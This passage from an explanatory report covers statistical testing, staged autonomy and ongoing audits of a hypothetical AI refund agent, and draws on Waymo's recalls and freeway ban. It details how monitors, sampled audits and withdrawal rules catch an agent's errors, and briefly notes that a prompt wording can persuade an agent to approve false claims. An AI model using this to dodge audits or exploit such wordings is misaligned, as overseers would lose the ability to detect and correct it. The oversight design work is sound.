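A better solution is to have an employee recheck the 108 reported errors. This costs about $108 and, if the employee is careful, removes the false ones. It doesn't recover the two errors that the judge missed. If a grader catches a share c of errors and the test finds none, the rule of three becomes

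bound ≈ 3 / (c × n)

With an 80% catch rate, the shop needs 3,750 clean requests to support an error rate of one in 1,000. If the catch rate were 39%, as it was for programmers looking for silent defects, the shop would need 7,700. The catch rate is itself an estimate, so the shop should use the low end of its range. If the judge caught 160 of 200 planted errors, the low end is 74%, and the shop needs about 4,050 clean requests.

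This correction assumes that planted errors are as easy to catch as real ones. A larger test can't reveal errors that neither the agent nor the judge can recognise, so someone has to check a sample against other evidence, such as the courier's records.

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same case. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) treats the agent and such a judge as a single random process. This keeps the statistics simple, but the resulting rate measures how often the judge approves the agent's work, not how often the work is right.

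### Inconclusive tests and small differences

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after a change, gives one of three verdicts. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is an 85% success rate, and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 trials. Its observed rate is 90%, but the confidence interval starts at about 79%, so the test is inconclusive. With 90 successes in 100 trials, the interval starts at about 83%, still below the threshold. The agent passes only with 180 successes in 200 trials. An ordinary pass/fail test would have approved it after 50 trials, despite the weak evidence.

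Comparing two versions takes even more data. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent should retry, verify its work, or hand over to another agent after a failure. It calculates how often a cautious statistical rule would identify the best action. When success rates differed by 40 percentage points, the rule identified the best action 97.9% of the time with 128 runs per action. When they differed by six points, it did so less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs per action.

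Their rule is stricter than most. A conventional test could usually tell an 80% success rate from an 86% one with about 480 runs of each version. But even the conventional test needs far more data when error rates are low. To have an 80% chance of showing that a new version has cut wrong refunds from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, the shop would need about 37,000 requests for each version.

Xu and colleagues also found that consistent results can be misleading. With one model, separate tests agreed on the best actions 85% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded only 1.4% of the time. The tests agreed because every action had failed, so all the actions tied for best.

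### Stopping when the results look good

The figures in the first table assume that the shop chooses the size of its test in advance, but it may be tempted to extend the test after an error. For example, it might plan 3,000 requests, find one error, extend the test to 4,740, find another, and extend it to 6,300. Each extension gives a bad agent another chance to pass. An agent whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 passes the original test 5% of the time. If the shop allows up to three such extensions, this rises to about 11%.

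*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing automatic control systems, suggests adding test cases only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves work, but the usual formulas must then be adjusted for the repeated checks. READY's ban on adjusting a failed threshold and retesting it on the same cases guards against a similar mistake.

Sequential tests let a company look at the results after every case. One way to understand them is as a bet. Someone starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the agent makes one error in 10,000 requests, not one in 1,000:

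- After each correct request, multiply the stake by 0.9999/0.999, which increases it by about 0.09%.
- After each error, multiply it by 0.0001/0.001, which leaves a tenth of it.

Each factor is the probability of that result at the lower error rate divided by its probability at the higher one. If the true rate is one in 1,000 or worse, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The shop can therefore check the stake as often as it likes and accept the agent as soon as the stake reaches 20.

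This flexibility requires few extra requests. Without errors, the stake reaches 20 after about 3,330 requests, compared with 3,000 for a test of fixed size. Each error adds about 2,560 requests. For severe errors, with both rates 100 times lower, the shop would need about 333,000 clean requests, plus 256,000 for each error.

The shop must choose the lower rate before it starts. In this example, an agent that makes one error in 2,000 requests meets the target but will probably never pass, because its errors shrink the stake faster than its correct requests increase it. A bet on one in 2,000 would suit that agent better, but it would take about 6,000 clean requests to pass.

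Bhardwaj uses an older relative of this method, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which also has a lower limit at which the company gives up. Bhardwaj estimates that, to tell a 90% success rate from 80%, the test needs an average of 52 trials for a good agent and 34 for a bad one, compared with 109 for a fixed test. The 34 seems to be a mistake, since the published formula gives about 54, but that is still roughly half the trials a fixed test needs.

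### Failures that nobody has seen yet

A company can fix the failures its test finds, so it may care more about the ones it hasn't seen. Good and Turing estimated the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. Suppose 3,000 test requests produce seven kinds of failure, three of which occurred only once. The chance that the next request produces a new kind of failure is then about three in 3,000, or one in 1,000.

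*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, November 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The method also uses a bet, which loses whenever a new kind of failure appears. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the bound was tighter than a standard Good-Turing bound, even one valid for only a single check. The paper also adapts the method to test cases that differ from live ones in a known way, and to cheap model judges that replace some of the human grading.

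This is a good test of whether the shop's list of failures is complete, but it does not bound the total error rate, because failures the shop has already seen don't count as new. If employees have found the gift-card problem but nobody has fixed it, the bound can be very low while the agent still gets every gift-card order wrong.

### Changing requests and deliberate attacks

A bound on the error rate applies only to requests like those in the test. Gift returns make up 2% of the shop's requests, so an error-free test of 3,000 requests includes about 60 of them, which gives a bound of 5% for gift returns alone. If they rise to 20% of requests after Christmas, they could cause 100 wrong refunds a week at an error rate the test didn't rule out. To lower the bound for gift returns to one in 1,000, the shop needs to test 3,000 of them without an error. That many take 15 weeks to arrive at the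 usual rate, so the shop should draw extra ones from past years.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) handles this by estimating the failure rate separately for each type of input and repeating the calculation with a range of prior beliefs. The spread of the results shows how much the average estimate depends on those beliefs, but it leaves out the uncertainty from a small sample, so it can't replace a confidence bound. A new model is a bigger change than a new mix of requests, and much of the evidence gathered on the old model no longer applies.

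The calculation also fails for attackers, because they don't choose requests at random. If only one wording in 100,000 persuades the agent to approve a false claim, ordinary customers will almost never use it, but a fraudster who discovers it can use it every day. Singh shows that no finite test can rule out an attacker who behaves normally until the company has approved the system.

Targeted attacks by the shop's own testers can provide much more evidence per attempt than random requests. In Kaur's example, an attack works on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so a single failure cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Random prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence that a system's harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. An attack that works equally often on safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence, however high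 its success rate.

Kaur's percentages are illustrative, so the shop has to measure its own. It can deliberately weaken a copy of the agent, for example by removing the identity check, and see whether its testers break that copy much more often than a sound one. If they don't, their failure to break the real agent is very little evidence that it is sound.

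## Widening autonomy in stages and withdrawing it

Even when an agent has done well in tests, it is safer to widen its autonomy in stages than to give it all of a company's live work at once. It is also safer to decide beforehand what the agent must achieve to reach the next stage and what will return it to an earlier one.

Two recent proposals set autonomy separately for each kind of work instead of for the whole agent. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give each skill its own level, which rises only with evidence and a person's recorded decision but falls automatically. *Soei* (2026) does much the same for coding agents, and would lower an agent's level if, for example, a model upgrade made its results on replayed tests worse.

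However, the promotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice* doesn't suit very low error rates. It requires reviewers to correct the agent less often than they did three periods earlier, so an agent that needed no corrections in either period would fail. Weber and Taneja's small pilot didn't test the rule. They also recommend planting errors, as the shop already does, to check that reviewers are still paying attention.

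### The refund agent's four stages

Suppose the refund contract, the two-model vote and the one-day hold together leave five wrong refunds a week, half of what the shop allows. The vote lets 13 through, and the hold stops eight of them. The shop could then widen the agent's autonomy over refunds like this:

| Stage | Requests the agent handles | Entry test | Error budget | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
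| Shadow, weeks 1–4 | All 10,000 a week, with no effect | The minimum test on about 200 closed requests | None, as nothing reaches customers | More than 22 wrong refunds found in four weeks |
| Approval, weeks 5–8 | 500, then 2,000, then 10,000 a week for two weeks | At most 22 wrong refunds found in 40,000 shadow requests | 1 wrong refund per 1,000 requests | More than 20 wrong refunds stopped by employees in a week |
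| Hold and sample audit, weeks 9–20 | 2,000 a week for two weeks, 5,000 for two, then 10,000 | 22,500 approved requests without a payment fault | The same | Ten wrong refunds found in four weeks |
| Unattended within its limits, from week 21 | All 10,000 a week | At most 11 wrong refunds found in 24,000 audits | The same | Five wrong refunds found in four weeks |

A severe error at any stage sends the operation that caused it back to approval the same day.

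In shadow mode, the agent works on live requests, but the harness records its actions without carrying them out. Employees handle every request as before. The harness has to show the agent the records as they stood when the request arrived, or the agent would see any refund the employee had already issued. Code then compares the agent's decision with the employee's, and a second employee settles any disagreement. If employees get one request in 200 wrong, there will be about 63 disagreements a week, so grading takes little time. At 50 cents a run, the model calls cost $20,000 over the four weeks.

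This comparison misses cases where the employee and the agent make the same mistake, such as accepting a doctored photograph. If it detects 80% of the agent's errors, finding at most 22 errors that the hold would have missed in 40,000 requests supports an error rate below one in 1,000. An agent with exactly that error rate would pass less than 5% of the time, while one that makes five errors a week would pass about 94% of the time.

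Shadow mode can't test everything, because customers answer the employee's questions rather than the agent's and no money moves. The approval stage tests the payment and message tools on real customers while an employee confirms each refund. It starts with 500 requests so that a faulty tool affects few people. Approvals are weak evidence of the agent's judgement, but a sharp rise in rejections is a warning. If employees catch 80% of wrong refunds, they would stop about ten a week, and chance alone would rarely push that above 20.

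In the third stage, a refund goes out after a one-day hold unless something stops it. Each week, employees audit 2,000 randomly chosen requests whose hold has ended. At first these are all the requests the agent handles without approval, and later they are one in five. Employees continue to approve the shop's other refunds until the agent takes them over. If the audits also catch 80% of errors, finding at most 11 errors in 24,000 requests supports an error rate of at most one in 1,000. An agent that makes five errors a week has about a 74% chance of passing. If it fails, the shop should keep auditing and start a new count, without lowering the standard.

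Free-text replies, the only possible source of severe errors, need their own schedule. Employees read every one, including the drafts from shadow mode, until they reach the 25,000 clean replies calculated earlier. That takes 30 weeks, so for ten weeks the agent would issue refunds unattended while a person still approved its free-text replies. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run computer networks, likewise argues for stricter checks as more autonomy makes failures more severe, though as a design rule rather than a measured result.

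### Why some audits should never stop

A company that stops checking a model's work also stops seeing its errors. Samani and Atkeson point out that a system that stopped checking a model's plans because most were valid wouldn't detect it if the plans got worse. A system that rarely uses a weak model also wouldn't detect it if the model improved, so they recommend continuing to send some work to every alternative.

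From week 21, the shop therefore still audits 500 random requests a week, at a cost of $500, so strictly speaking the agent never reaches "no routine review". The table shows how likely each audit is to trigger its withdrawal rule within four weeks if auditors catch 80% of errors.

| Wrong refunds that become final each week | 2,000 audits a week, limit of ten errors | 500 audits a week, limit of five errors |
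|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 (the target) | 11% | 2% |
| 20 | 82% | 22% |
| 40 | Over 99% | 76% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With the smaller audit, the shop would quickly notice a collapse in the agent's accuracy but could miss a doubling of its error rate for months. That is tolerable for wrong refunds, since ten extra ones cost the shop about $400 a week, less than the audit itself. The same delay wouldn't be acceptable for leaked addresses, so code should scan every message for other customers' details.

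A shop can make its audits more productive by choosing doubtful requests more often, as long as it weights each error by the inverse of its chance of selection, π. Allowing for the auditors' catch rate, c, as well, the estimated number of errors is

Σ 1 / (π × c), added up over the errors found

Suppose the shop audits one in five of the 2,000 most doubtful requests and one in 80 of the other 8,000, again 500 audits a week. In four weeks the auditors find six errors, all among the doubtful requests. Each error stands for five requests, or 6.25 after allowing for missed errors, so the estimate is about nine wrong refunds a week. Applying the raw rate of six errors in 2,000 audits to all requests would give 30 a week, which is too high because doubtful requests are audited more often.

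The danger is in the other group, where only 400 requests are audited in four weeks. Even if those audits find no errors, there could still be about 75 wrong refunds a week, and a single error would add 25 a week to the estimate. Because very uneven sampling makes the estimated total unstable, it is safer to give every request a reasonable chance of selection. The harness should draw the sample and record each request's chance of selection, and the agent should have no way of knowing which requests were selected.

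### Withdrawing part of an agent's autonomy

A company doesn't have to choose between full autonomy and none. Samani and Atkeson list six ways to change how much a system relies on a model:

| What changes | At the shop | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment: who decides | Employees take over gift returns | Enough trained employees |
| Influence: how much the model's answer counts | A payment needs both models' approval, not a majority of three | A second source of judgement |
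| Invocation: when to ask the model | Code refuses requests past the 30-day limit without asking it | A rule that can decide |
| Oversight: how often someone checks | Audits rise from 500 to 2,000 a week | Auditors |
| Persistence: whether an earlier decision stands | Employees recheck refunds still in the hold | The hold |
| Latitude: what the model may choose | The refund limit drops from $100 to $50 | A limit enforced outside the model |

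The last column is easy to neglect, but a system can rely less on a model only if something else can do the model's work. Going back to approval would take about 92 hours of reviewing a week, even with the best approval design described earlier. Going back to shadow mode means that employees do the work themselves, which at five minutes a request takes 833 hours a week, or about 21 full-time employees. A shop that has moved those people to other jobs can't carry out its own withdrawal rule, so it should either keep some of them practiced at handling refunds or accept that refunds will be delayed.

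### Old results and gradual change

An agent's error rate can drift, meaning that it changes gradually or without an obvious cause. A long record of good results can then hide recent bad ones. Samani and Atkeson suggest borrowing from discounted bandits, learning methods that choose between options and give old outcomes less weight. For the shop's equal-chance audit, the estimate could be

error rate = Σ (γ^a × errors found) / Σ (γ^a × c × requests audited)

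Here a is the age of each week's results and γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, results from seven weeks ago count about half as much as this week's. Suppose the agent makes five wrong refunds a week for a year and then suddenly makes 40. After four weeks, a plain average of all results would be about 7.5, still within the target, while the discounted estimate would be about 17. The discounted estimate is noisier, though, because it rests on roughly ten weeks' worth of audits.

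Some signs of drift can be tracked without grading. The shop's two models disagree on about 70 requests a week. A week with 100 disagreements is very unlikely to be due to chance, so someone should look at what those requests have in common. It is also worth plotting the mix of requests, the share refunded, the number of refunds cancelled during the hold and the number of complaints every week. None of these can replace the audit, since a new kind of fake photograph could fool both models without making them disagree.

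### What voids earlier evidence

Discounting works poorly when the shop itself makes the change. Samani and Atkeson advise recording what changed and re-estimating reliability each time. It also helps to change one thing at a time. In one case they describe, engineers moved a system of agents to a new 3D printer, but the agents' documentation changed too, so it would have been hard to tell which one caused any change in performance.

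| Change | Evidence it voids | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Nearly everything about the agent's judgement, including its confidence scores and which errors it shares with the second model | Limits enforced outside the model |
| New prompt or refund policy | Results on the affected requests and, for a new policy, the agreed answers | Tests of the payment tool |
| New or altered tool | Results and proofs for every action that uses it | Results on actions that don't use it |
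| New customer group | The assumption that old error rates apply to that group | Results for existing customers |
| New auditors or a new model judge | The measured catch rate | The logs, which they can grade again |

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The shadow stage leaves the shop with 40,000 requests and settled decisions, so it can build one cheaply:

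1. Take 3,000 of those requests at random, every request the agent has ever got wrong in live use, and a set of attempts to provoke severe errors.
2. Run the old and new versions on all of them, on copies of the shop's systems. Run the past failures five times each.
3. Have an employee examine every request where the two versions decide differently.
4. Repeat the tool-fault tests and the attacks on the agent's limits.
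5. Reject the new version if it makes a severe error, repeats a failure that the shop had fixed, or breaks clearly more requests than it repairs. If it breaks eight and repairs one, chance would produce a split that bad only about one time in 50.

Passing justifies only a gradual release. The shop would first run a new model in shadow beside the old version, then give it 2,000 requests a week and audit all of them while the old version handles the rest. This also lets the shop go back to the old version if the new one fails, as long as the vendor still offers the old one.

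Waymo's driverless taxis provide a well-documented example of an upgrade failure. On 22 September 2025, one slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop sign. Waymo noticed this while monitoring its fleet. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers only software from the 20 August release up to the 5 November release, which implies that an update introduced the fault.

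The fix needed testing as much as the upgrade did. In November 2026, the regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed it. If the shop fixes the gift-card problem, it should keep requiring approval for gift-card orders until new results show that the fix works.

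### How companies widen autonomy now

Many companies are keeping human approval for longer. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that VentureBeat asked companies in July and August whether agents may change live software based on automated evaluations alone. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share that allowed this for some changes, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, when 32% already allowed it and 24% were working towards it. The share that expected to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

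Of the August survey's 140 respondents, 16% had no autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on about 118 people and has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. The two surveys reached different, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The August group included more people with the final say on AI purchases, but the figure also fell among them, from 88% to 61%. The surveys are decent evidence of a change among people like these, but not across all companies, and the question was about software changes rather than work such as refunds.

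The same survey suggests a reason for caution, though it doesn't establish what caused the fall. Of the respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% had seen an agent or other language-model feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers in the past year. In another 2026 survey, Oliver Wyman's *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?*, 70% of chief information officers required human approval at each step, and only 10% could describe the core governance information for every agent they had in production.

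Individual companies publish little about the steps in between. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how, at the ride-hailing company Lyft, customer-support experts write prompts for agents that handle simple issues, engineers review the prompts, and data scientists run evaluations. People handle cases involving fraud or safety. Such accounts mostly report how a company organised the work or how much time it saved. Lorica also warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. Error rates from before and after a company removed a check would be far more useful.

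### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Driverless taxis offer a fuller public record of regulators and a company granting autonomy in parts and then withdrawing it. California approves Waymo's service by area. Until November 2025, the approved northern area covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Freeway driving is a further step, which Waymo had taken in five of its 13 US operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

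In 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used public crash reports and adjusted for where its cars drive. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an insurance institute's study of about 50 million earlier miles found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police overall, but that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

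Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, where the problems occurred. The first four rows of the table draw on Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the last two draw on Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Freeway driving |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted until Waymo had improved its response to closures |
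| 18 May | Seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted again |
| 16 June | Waymo began installing new software | Still restricted |
| 25 June | Waymo judged the cars ready | Resumed |
| 5 and 6 November | Three cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic | Continued |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo from its freeways | Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market |

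Waymo's city rides continued throughout the November pause in freeway rides. Before freeway rides resume in California, the state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. On 20 November, Waymo was still working on a fix for how its cars handle closed lanes, Claims Journal reports.

The shop can withdraw autonomy from one kind of request and keep it for the rest, as Waymo did when it stopped only one kind of driving. If the agent mishandles gift returns after Christmas, only those 2,000 requests a week need to go back to approval. The shop can also avoid a problem Waymo had in June, when it resumed freeway driving nine days after the first cars received new software. That was too soon to have much live evidence that a rare fault was gone.

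In other ways, an office agent is harder to supervise than a taxi. The shop has to search for its wrong refunds, whereas a crash is hard to miss and Waymo must report it. The shop also has to measure its own employees' error rate, because it has no equivalent of the police records that supply a human crash rate. A map shows whether a car is on a freeway, but the shop may depend on the agent itself to recognise a gift return, and the restriction would not be applied if the agent put the request in the wrong category. The main advantage of refunds is that the shop has a day to stop a wrong one, while a car heading into a construction zone has seconds.
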